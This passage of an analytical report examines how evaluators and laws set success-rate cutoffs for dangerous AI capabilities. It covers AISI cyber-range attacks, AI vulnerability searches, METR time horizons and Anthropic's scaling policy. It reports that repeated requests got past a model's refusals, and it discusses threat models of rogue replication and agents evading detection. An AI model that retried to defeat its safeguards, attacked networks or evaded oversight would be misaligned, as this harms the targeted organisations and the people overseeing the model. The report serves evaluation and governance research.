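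Only Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 have success rates clearly below 50%. For the other models, ten attempts are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below 50%. Evaluators would need about 150 attempts to distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full-length attempt by Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 150 attempts would cost about $13,000, which is affordable.

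These are success rates on a single task. A model that finishes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts does not necessarily have a 50% horizon of 20 hours, because it might do much better or worse on other 20-hour tasks. AISI did not use its simulated networks to estimate time horizons because it had only two. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts, so a regulator who had cleared the model after the April tests would have been wrong within weeks.

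Counting only complete takeovers also leaves out how far the failed attempts got. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average across its ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and its nine failed attempts reached about step 15.

The models also failed later than they would have if every step carried the same chance of failure. Under that assumption, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would complete 18 steps on average, four fewer than Mythos Preview did, and a model that finished 10% would average 12, five fewer than Kimi K3 did. The models seem to get stuck at a few hard steps late in the attack, though ten attempts are too few to prove it. If so, a moderately skilled person who could help a model past one of those steps would succeed more often than the model does alone.

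AISI warns that The Last Ones is easier than a real network. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models face no penalty for actions that would set off a security alert. Its designers also deliberately included a route through it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

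### Larger computing budgets

AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the AISI paper that introduced the two networks, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the token limit added a similar amount of progress, and the gains did not level off. AISI expected the first version of Mythos Preview to get further with more than 100 million tokens too.

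*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, compared five models on The Last Ones. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, at a high average number of steps but short of all 32.

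An attacker would therefore spend money differently on different models. A longer attempt may turn a failure into a success if the model is still improving when its budget runs out, but if it has levelled off, starting again is probably the better use of the money. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget into several shorter attempts helped less on coding and maths tasks where a model's earlier actions persist, as they do in a network, than on plain question answering. They did not run that comparison on the hacking tests.

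Token limits can also affect whether a model appears able to do a task reliably. AISI has six shorter hacking exercises that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of them with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and on every attempt at all six without the limit.

The scoring rule matters just as much when success is rare. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five attempts solved it, to exclude lucky successes. A model with a 30% success rate would pass that test 47% of the time, and one with a 10% rate would pass 8% of the time. The rule makes sense for comparing generations of models, but a law that used it would miss most capabilities like Kimi K3's on The Last Ones.

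### From a minority of attempts to all of them

AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models took control in every attempt they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

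Even twelve successes in twelve attempts would not settle a case under an 80% cutoff, because at 95% confidence the true success rate could still be as low as 78%. A regulator would need 14 successes in a row to show at that confidence level that the rate exceeds 80%, but only five to show that it exceeds 50%.

The attempts were also cheap. The median attempt cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Because every completed attempt succeeded, these figures are also roughly the cost per success.

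On Zero Energy, the tested models went from never succeeding to always succeeding, with none in between. AISI might have missed a low success rate in Sol. If Sol had 12 attempts, as its successors did, its failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. On The Last Ones, the first completion came in April, and by May a newer version of the same model succeeded in most of its attempts. A law that waited for a 50% success rate would have lost only weeks of warning. On either network, a rule triggered by the first success would have given little advance notice of reliable success.

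Zero Energy overstates the danger in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked updates released since September 2026, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations use. But AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human directing the model could improve the models' results.

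### Searching software for flaws

Tests of whether models can find software flaws have shown rare success for longer. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 on a flaw he had already found in the part of the Linux operating system that shares files over a network. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes giving the model about 3,300 lines of code and asking it 100 times to look for that kind of flaw. It found the flaw in 8 attempts and reported no flaw in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false alarms, although his three figures add up to 102. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 attempts and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

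He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, including much more of the surrounding code, and it found the known flaw in 1 of 100 attempts. If the true success rate was 1%, there was a 37% chance that all 100 attempts would fail, and Heelan would have concluded that the model could not do the task.

The more important result came from attempts that Heelan's test counted as failures. He found a real flaw that he had not known about in the other reports from the second batch. A program that checked only for the known flaw would have marked that report wrong. Tests with a fixed answer can therefore understate what a model finds in real code, and a regulator who relied on them would miss the most important flaws.

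By 2026 the searches were much larger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search of open-source software before the model's limited release. About 1,000 attempts on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines over a network. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg, a program that many video services use, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. One was 16 years old, though Anthropic thought attackers would struggle to exploit it.

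The Anthropic team also tested how often models could turn a known flaw into a working attack on the Firefox browser's code. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. This is the best evidence for counting rare success as a warning, because a success rate of around 1% or less in one model preceded routine success in another that Anthropic announced about two months later.

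### Separating real finds from false alarms

Heelan estimated that his larger test produced about one real find for every 50 false ones. If an expert needed an hour to assess each report, at the $143.61 hourly rate Kwa and colleagues used for experts, finding one real flaw would cost about $7,300 in expert time. When a reader objected that such models do not truly reason about code, Heelan replied that with a way to verify results, it doesn't matter if 99% of the output is nonsense.

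Anthropic could verify many of the flaws automatically. It concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, which a standard tool detects when they occur in a running program. Carlini and colleagues reported no false alarms in the FFmpeg search. In an earlier project with Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent 112 such reports to the makers of Firefox, and all were real.

The tool cannot show whether a real flaw matters, so a second copy of the model reviewed each report and screened out minor problems. Professional reviewers then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic disclosed the flaws to the software's maintainers. Across 198 reports, the reviewers' severity rating matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and was within one level 98% of the time.

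Automatic checking works less well for flaws in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. The program doesn't crash or do anything else a tool could easily recognise as forbidden, so someone has to know what it was meant to do. Rare success on such flaws is worth less to an attacker because more of the effort goes into checking.

### The cost of one find

The OpenBSD search cost at most $20 per attempt on average, but the cost per success depends on what counts as a success.

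| What counts as a success | Successes in about 1,000 attempts | Highest cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| The most serious flaw only | 1 | $20,000 |
| Any finding, if there were about 40 | 40 | $500 |

The attempt that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which attempt would succeed.

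Even $20,000 is a modest price. At Kwa and colleagues' hourly rate, it would pay an expert for about 139 hours, or three and a half weeks. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, whose developers are unusually careful about security, so there is little reason to think one expert would have found it in that time. An attacker could also use the flaw against many organisations, since it affected any OpenBSD machine that responded to ordinary network connections.

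A second search of 1,000 attempts would probably not produce 40 new findings at the same price, because it would find some of the same flaws again. Anthropic had each attempt focus on a different file, and only some files contain flaws, so the 4% success rate is an average over many different tasks.

The same averaging makes a percentage cutoff hard to apply to any search of this kind. In another test, Anthropic made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reached the most severe result, full control over what the program does, on ten separate targets that had all the latest security updates. Opus 4.6 never reached that result. Mythos Preview's success rate was 0.14%, so its ten successes would not count under a 50% cutoff, or even a 1% cutoff. A perfect searcher might not reach 1%, because nobody knows how many of the 7,000 entry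 points contain a flaw that serious.

Mythos Preview failed at some goals however many times it tried. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it had found flaws that an outsider could trigger, but it could not build a working remote attack from any of them. It did build attacks that gave full control to someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. Carlini and colleagues attributed the failure of the remote attacks to the kernel's layers of protection. They expect defences that only make an attack tedious to become weaker, because a model can easily repeat tedious work, but they expect hard barriers to keep their value.

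Defenders can retry as well. A month into an Anthropic programme that gave selected companies and software developers access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, with a false-alarm rate its team considered better than that of human testers. Repair was slower, and in April maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. An attacker who repeated the search could find some of the others before they were fixed.

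### Who notices the failures

Searching code offline meets most of the four conditions under which repeated attempts lead to harm. An attempt costs tens of dollars. Many of the flaws found crash the program, which confirms them. Giving each attempt a different file makes it less likely that they all fail for the same reason. Anthropic ran its searches on machines cut off from the internet, so the software's owners could not have known how many had failed.

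An attacker who finds a flaw harms no one until they turn it into a working attack and use it on someone's machine. But they can also do most of that work offline, on their own copy of the program. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and produced working attacks for more than half of them. A defender might see only the final, rehearsed attempt. Advocates of a low cutoff have the stronger case for this kind of work, because the attacker's budget is almost the only limit on the number of attempts.

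The longer a break-in to a live network takes, the more chances defenders have to notice it. In the Zero Energy test, the median attempt took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. Both succeeded every time, but if defenders had a 5% chance of spotting the intruder in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would stay hidden through an attempt of median length 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 11% of the time. A cutoff based on undefended tests ignores this effect of speed.

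Detection matters even more for models that often fail. If the first version of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 30%, and defenders noticed half of its failures and then shut the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would be 46%. At a 10% success rate, which Kimi K3 may have, the chance would be 18%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time in an undefended test could therefore pose little danger to any one well-defended organisation, which supports a higher cutoff.

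The answer changes if the attacker does not care which organisation they break into. Suppose someone uses the 10% model against 100 similar networks, moving to the next one whenever defenders shut them out. Each network sees 1.8 attempts on average, and about 18 of the 100 are breached. If an attempt costs $46, AISI's estimate for the downloadable model GLM-5.2, each break-in costs $460, the same as without detection. Detection limits the damage to each network, but it raises the attacker's cost per break-in only if being caught has further consequences, such as arrest or the loss of equipment, or if defenders warn one another.

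Test results from 2026 give little evidence of how often defenders notice repeated AI attempts. Zero Energy's machines ran automatic protection software, and the two Astra models still succeeded. But nobody monitored the network, and neither people nor AI systems responded to alerts. Zorz lists this gap among AISI's main caveats. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should include active defenders. AISI said in April that it planned to test models against monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy provides only part of that.

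Detection may be weaker than the calculations above assume. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a recent case in which a group of autonomous AI agents kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries, though one case cannot show how often defenders stop such attacks sooner. RAND also saw one AI model build on the progress a different model had made in the same system, which saved time and money. If defenders only partly clean up a break-in, a failed attempt can make the next one more likely to succeed, so the chance of eventual success could be higher than the pass@k formula predicts.

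The company that provides a closed model may also notice, since it can monitor how people use the model and ban a customer after a string of suspicious attempts. It can do this even when the search takes place offline and the software's owner sees nothing. Nobody can do this for a model that attackers run on their own machines. Safeguards built into such a model offer limited protection, and retrying can defeat those too. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model, occasionally refused hacking exercises, but that repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

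AISI estimated in the summer that downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A 50% success cutoff would have exempted Kimi K3 on its July result. But at a 10% success rate, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one complete takeover of a network like The Last Ones. At $46 each, those attempts would cost about $1,300, less than half the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time at Kwa and colleagues' rate.

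## How developers and evaluators set success rates in safety tests

AI companies and the organisations that test their models have already had to decide how often a model must succeed before it counts as having a dangerous ability. Companies publish frameworks describing the abilities that call for stronger precautions, and report test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Their cutoffs have ranged from a single success in up to 30 attempts to an average success rate above 50%.

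### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two autonomy thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic thought it could rule out both by showing that a model had not reached a simpler, earlier checkpoint, the ability to do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on its own.

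If a model had reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would have started testing for the two thresholds, published an update and aimed to have stronger protections against theft of the model in place or nearly so, but it would not have had to stop a release. This favours a low success rate, because a false alarm would have meant some extra testing, while a missed one could have left a dangerous model poorly protected. Anthropic also promised to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was well below it.

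However, the checkpoint's definition gives no success rate. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online post about the policy, quotes a fuller wording, in which the tasks would take a human expert two to eight hours and the checkpoint is a step on the way to "robust, fully autonomous systems". Such systems might greatly accelerate AI development, or earn money and use it to run copies of themselves that would be hard to shut down. The word "robust" suggests high reliability, but it describes these later systems rather than the checkpoint meant to give early warning of them.

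Without a specified success rate, nobody can tell whether a model has reached the checkpoint. METR's December 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 imply an average success rate of about 63% on two-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. With a 20% cutoff, the model passes across this range of task lengths. With a 50% cutoff, it passes only on the shorter tasks, and with an 80% cutoff, it doesn't pass on any of them.

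Anthropic used two different success rates in tests reported in its 2025 system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. For the SWE-bench Verified problems that engineers had estimated would take more than an hour, the cutoff was an average success rate of 50%. For a METR task in which the model writes a program to find duplicate entries in a dataset, the cutoff was reaching a target score in 20% of attempts.

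The 50% cutoff applies to an average over many problems, which does not show how much retrying would raise the success rate. The 20% cutoff applies to a single task, and a model that just meets it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

Applying a 20% cutoff also takes many attempts. If testers ran 30 attempts and required at least six successes, a model with a true success rate of 20% would pass 57% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would pass 7% of the time. The policy's definition doesn't imply either 20% or 50%, so a developer could have defended a different pair of numbers just as well.

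### Counting any success in hacking tests

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set much lower success rates for hacking tests. In system cards from 2024 and 2025, OpenAI reported results on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It used a measure called pass@12, which counts an exercise as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. OpenAI described its risk tests as a lower bound on what its models could do, because longer attempts or better supporting tools might bring out more. Allowing 12 attempts is consistent with trying not to underestimate a model, since an attacker would not stop after one failure.

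Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 similarly counted a hacking challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the challenge's complexity.

A rule that counts any success still has a cutoff, which depends on the number of attempts. If a model's success rate on a task is p, it has an even chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts when

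p = 1 − 0.5^(1/k)

The table gives this rate for several rules, including the UK AI Security Institute's requirement of two successes in five.

| Rule | Success rate at which a task has an even chance of counting |
|---|---|
| Two successes in 5 attempts (AISI) | 31% |
| Any success in 5 attempts (Google DeepMind's minimum) | 13% |
| Any success in 12 attempts (OpenAI) | 5.6% |
| Any success in 30 attempts (Google DeepMind's maximum) | 2.3% |

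Google DeepMind's rule therefore covers a nearly sixfold range of success rates. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 41% chance of solving a challenge at least once in five attempts and a 96% chance in 30. A developer who wanted to report fewer dangerous abilities could give the model fewer attempts.

Hacking evaluators adopted this kind of scoring because it rewards retrying, and researchers who test AI for ordinary work have rejected it for the same reason. *StructureClaw* (2026), a test of AI systems on structural engineering, leaves out pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, because it "would reward retrying" when the setting under test allows a single attempt. A hacker who retrieves the hidden text knows at once that the attempt worked, but an engineer with three designs would still have to find out which one was sound.

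### Estimating success rates too small to observe

Testers can estimate a success rate by counting successes only if they make enough attempts to see one. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes two ways to address this problem. Its tests included whether models could acquire resources and spread copies of themselves.

The milestone method divides a long task into stages. Testers start the model at each stage from the state a successful attempt would have reached, let it try several times, and multiply the stages' success rates. If a task has four stages and the model succeeds on five of ten attempts at each, the estimate for the whole task is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Ten attempts at the whole task would give a much poorer estimate, because at that success rate there is about a 50% chance that all ten would fail.

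The expert best-of-N method can estimate a success rate even for a task that the model has never completed alone. At each step, the model proposes N possible actions and an expert picks the most promising one. The testers then lower the estimate to account for this help. If the expert chose among eight options at each of five steps, the model would have made the same choices by chance once in 8^5, or 32,768, attempts.

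*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) recalculates one of the original results. Phuong and colleagues gave two Gemini 1.0 models, Pro and Ultra, ten unguided attempts at each of the four stages of a task called "Implement paper", and both models failed every time. The researchers assumed beforehand that all success rates were equally likely at each stage. They reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 for the chance of completing the whole task, with a 97.5% probability that the true chance was below that bound.

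Under the same assumption, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper limit of about 9%. The milestone method used the same number of attempts, each covering only one stage, and gave a limit more than 200 times lower. Almost all of that reduction comes from multiplying four separate estimates, so the low figure depends on the assumption that the estimates for each stage can be multiplied.

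Even a success rate of one in 2,700 is not negligible if someone can easily repeat the task, because about 8,100 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* points out that Phuong and colleagues gave no guarantee for a series of attempts, and that their kind of upper limit does not cap how often the procedure would wrongly clear a model with a given true success rate.

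Højmark and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024). Both gave less noisy estimates than repeating the whole task, but the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks, and the expert method underestimated it on all of them, by a larger margin.

Researchers traced the milestone method's error to its restrictive assumptions. Suppose, for example, that a model begins half of its attempts with a good plan that carries it through all four stages of a task, and the other half with a bad plan that fails at every stage. Its true success rate is 50%. Testers who start it afresh at each stage will measure 50% four times, multiply the four rates and report 6%. A model may also take a route that the testers' stages do not describe.

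For the expert method, Højmark and colleagues blamed the discount itself. If four of the eight options at each step would work, the model has a one-in-two chance of choosing one that works without help. Its chance of doing so at all five steps is one in 32, about a thousand times the chance that the discount assumes.

An estimate that is too low is a safety problem, because testers may clear a model that can do the task. Since the true rate is probably higher than either method's estimate, a high estimate is a reason to worry and a low one offers little reassurance. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* reused the "Implement paper" results in October 2026 to calculate its own limit, but called the calculation a heuristic, not a proof, partly because the prepared starting points may differ from the situations a model reaches by itself.

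### METR's level of concern

METR has assessed a different kind of danger, mainly using the 50% horizon. In a November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered two routes to an AI takeover. In one, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. In the other, which it calls rogue replication, AI systems obtain the money and computers they need to operate without humans, and avoid being shut down.

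METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. It then projected how far OpenAI's models might progress over the next six months, allowing for the possibility that the company already had similar models in internal use 60 days before release. Its pessimistic projection was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and it considered even 20 hours too short for a model to pose a catastrophic risk by either route. It did not say what horizon would concern it. In August 2025 it had reached the same conclusion about GPT-5 and about further improvements no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5.

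The choice of a 50% success rate affects the result substantially. On the two shared-shape curves, the 10% horizon is roughly 7 to 14 times as long as the 50% horizon, which would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 10% horizon at about 19 to 38 hours. By that measure, the model was already at or beyond the 20 hours that METR treated as its ceiling for the next six months.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled person more than 20 hours, a stargazing planner and a text-based adventure game. All five attempts at each project failed, including those by an earlier version of the model. Five failures in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. If the model had a 10% chance of success on every attempt, all ten would still fail about a third of the time.

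METR also calculated a horizon for an imaginary "composite" agent that did as well on each task as the best agent it had tested. That raised the 50% horizon to about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR suspected were faulty. Both estimates are under 20 hours, even though METR warned that this method gives too high a figure because it uses the luckiest agent's result on each task. METR also said that nobody could build such an agent with one attempt per task. Someone who could try many agents and recognise a success would come closer to the composite's performance, and an attacker with a checkable task is roughly in that position.

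METR wants high reliability mainly because both dangers require it. It argued that AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight to produce a tenfold speed-up. In at least some areas, it said, reading and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth as long as writing it without AI, so a researcher who does that review cannot become ten times faster.

The same reasoning gives the success rate an agent needs to cut a researcher's average time on a task by 90%. Suppose the task takes the researcher H hours by hand, instructing the agent and checking its attempt takes v hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the researcher does the task by hand after a failure, the average time is v + (1 − p)H. This is at most a tenth of H when p is at least 0.9 + v/H. If instructing and checking take 5% of H, the agent has to succeed at least 95% of the time.

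If the agent instead tries again after each failure, the researcher spends v hours checking each attempt, or v/p hours on average for each success. The speed-up is then at least tenfold if p is at least 10v/H. If checking takes 5% of the task's length, the agent needs a 50% success rate, but if checking takes 1%, it needs only 10%. So METR's argument for high reliability is strong for work that people must read closely, but much weaker for work that a program can check, such as making existing code faster without changing its results.

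METR argued that rogue replication would require AI systems to carry out complicated operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop them. A system with a 90% chance of getting each of 20 necessary steps right would complete all of them only about 12% of the time. Many copies trying separately could improve the odds that one survived, but their failures would also alert investigators.

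METR also expected benchmark results to overstate the danger. Earlier agents had solved many hour-long coding tasks in its tests but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR's early 2025 study of experienced open-source developers found little or no productivity gain from AI, although the best models then had 50% horizons of about an hour.

The projection applied only to OpenAI, and only if progress stayed on trend. METR's corrected estimate from March 2026 for the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an upper limit of 66 hours. METR has since relied less on a single number. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared with it, including internal ones, had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment",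 a group of agents operating without human knowledge or permission.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. Starting a deployment might take only one lucky attempt, while keeping it going requires repeated success. An agent with a 95% chance of escaping notice each day would go undetected for a month only about a fifth of the time.

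### Low cutoffs and checkable tasks

Most of the low success-rate cutoffs are in hacking tests, where success is easy to recognise. The higher ones are in tests of AI research and independent operation, where the feared outcome usually requires many successes in a row.

| Test | Feared outcome | Cutoff | Can a program recognise success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind hacking exercises | A break-in | Any success in 5 to 30 attempts | Yes |
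| Anthropic's duplicate-finding task | Automated AI research | 20% of attempts | Yes |
| Anthropic's hard software problems | Automated AI research | 50% on average | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Tenfold faster AI research, or rogue replication | 50% horizon above 20 hours | Mostly |

But checkability does not explain the whole pattern. Programs score all the tasks that Anthropic and METR used, so an evaluator could have applied pass@k to any of them. The evaluators set higher cutoffs because the tasks stood in for research jobs that no program can score. If they had been worried about someone using the model to write one particular piece of software, a low cutoff would have made more sense for the same tasks.

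The scoring rule also affects which models look dangerous. DeepSWE-preview, the coding model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, would fall below a 50% cutoff if scored by its average success rate, but above it if one success in five attempts were enough.

Anthropic's earlier checkpoint was meant to give warning, which favours a low cutoff, but the dangers in question require reliability. A model's success rate on two-to-eight-hour tasks has to reach 20% before it can reach 80%, so a low cutoff would have given warning without implying that a model at that level was dangerous.

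### What replaced the checkpoint

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives no task length or success rate for AI research. The new threshold can be met in two ways.

The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive costs, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. A model could fail often and still meet that cost limit. If each attempt cost a tenth of what the researcher would have cost, and checking were free, a model with a 2% success rate would cost five times as much as the researcher per success. But the models would have to replace researchers in all their work, including judging which experiments are worth doing, and checking those judgments is expensive.

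The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at double the normal rate, or two years' progress in one, measured against both its own expectations and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research accounts for a substantial part of the change. If computing power and better methods normally multiply effective computation by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

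This test doesn't need a success rate, because it measures AI's effect on research and not its record on tasks. A system counts only if it speeds up research, however reliable it is. The disadvantage is that evidence of a doubling may arrive only after it has begun. Anthropic itself says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

The policy no longer specifies its tests because, Anthropic says, AI is developing too quickly to set out in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead asks for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety". It concedes the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

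### Criticism and replies

Critics had argued that the tests could no longer give a warning. *wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quoted one who observed that all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation, meaning that models scored near the maximum. Heavy users at the company reported that AI made them about twice as productive at the median. The critic saw very little evidence ruling out a dramatic acceleration soon, but suspected that the reported gains were inflated. A reply in the thread rejected the gains because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

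METR made a similar complaint about Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which concluded that the risk from automated research was low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

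Once a fixed test stops working, a developer may rely on its staff's opinions of a model instead, as the survey shows. This gives outsiders much less to check than a fixed cutoff does. A 50% cutoff on a set of software problems is arbitrary, but anyone can apply it to a published score.

Anthropic's defenders say that its old policy promised more than it could deliver. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by a member of Anthropic's staff, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some readers. It argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic itself argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

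GovAI, a research group on AI governance, accepted part of this in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. It valued the new risk reports but noted that they still depend largely on the company's own reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

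The new threshold soon raised the same problems as the old cutoffs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered by Anthropic's August report was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in mid-July.

Its companion study from November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the central estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

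The threshold of double the normal rate therefore falls in the middle of the range, and whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on who has the burden of proof. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the evidence as showing that it had. She works at METR but took no part in the study and was giving her own view. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

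Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

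## What laws, red lines and tool-AI proposals say about success rates

Developers had to choose success rates to score their tests, but none of the bills, statutes, codes and proposals discussed here gives a success rate or a task length in hours for autonomous work. Whether they cover an unreliable system therefore depends on words such as "can", "able to" and "effectively". To compare these wordings, suppose a system completes a dangerous 40-hour task in 2% of attempts.

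In a comment on the US government's AI action plan, the evaluator METR described measuring the length of the tasks that systems can do "at a given level of reliability". The legal texts refer to long or independent work without specifying a success rate.

### Tool AI and strong autonomy

In the tool-AI essay Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems into risk tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if it "is able to perform, or can easily be made to perform" long series of steps or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. A system that succeeds at such a task once in fifty attempts is able to perform it, so on a plain reading it counts as strongly autonomous.

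The bar for intelligence is higher, since a system must match human experts, but only on the tasks it does best. It could therefore get its intelligence rating from short tasks that it completes reliably and its autonomy rating from a long task that it rarely finishes. If it were also general, its developer would need a national authority to approve a safety and security plan before training, and a safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm before release. The tiers would ban such a system only if it also exceeded a computing limit, set at 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 operations per second in use.

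Another part of the essay favours the developer. Aguirre would make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems liable for harm even when they were not at fault, but he would exempt "passive" AI, which has very limited ability to perform complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement. A developer could argue that a system with a 2% success rate has very limited ability. Aguirre also notes that a person must get each step right about 97% of the time to finish a 20-step task half the time. By the same arithmetic, a system that finishes the task once in fifty attempts gets each step right about 82% of the time. Aguirre does not settle whether that is strong autonomy or very limited ability.

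### Bills on superintelligence

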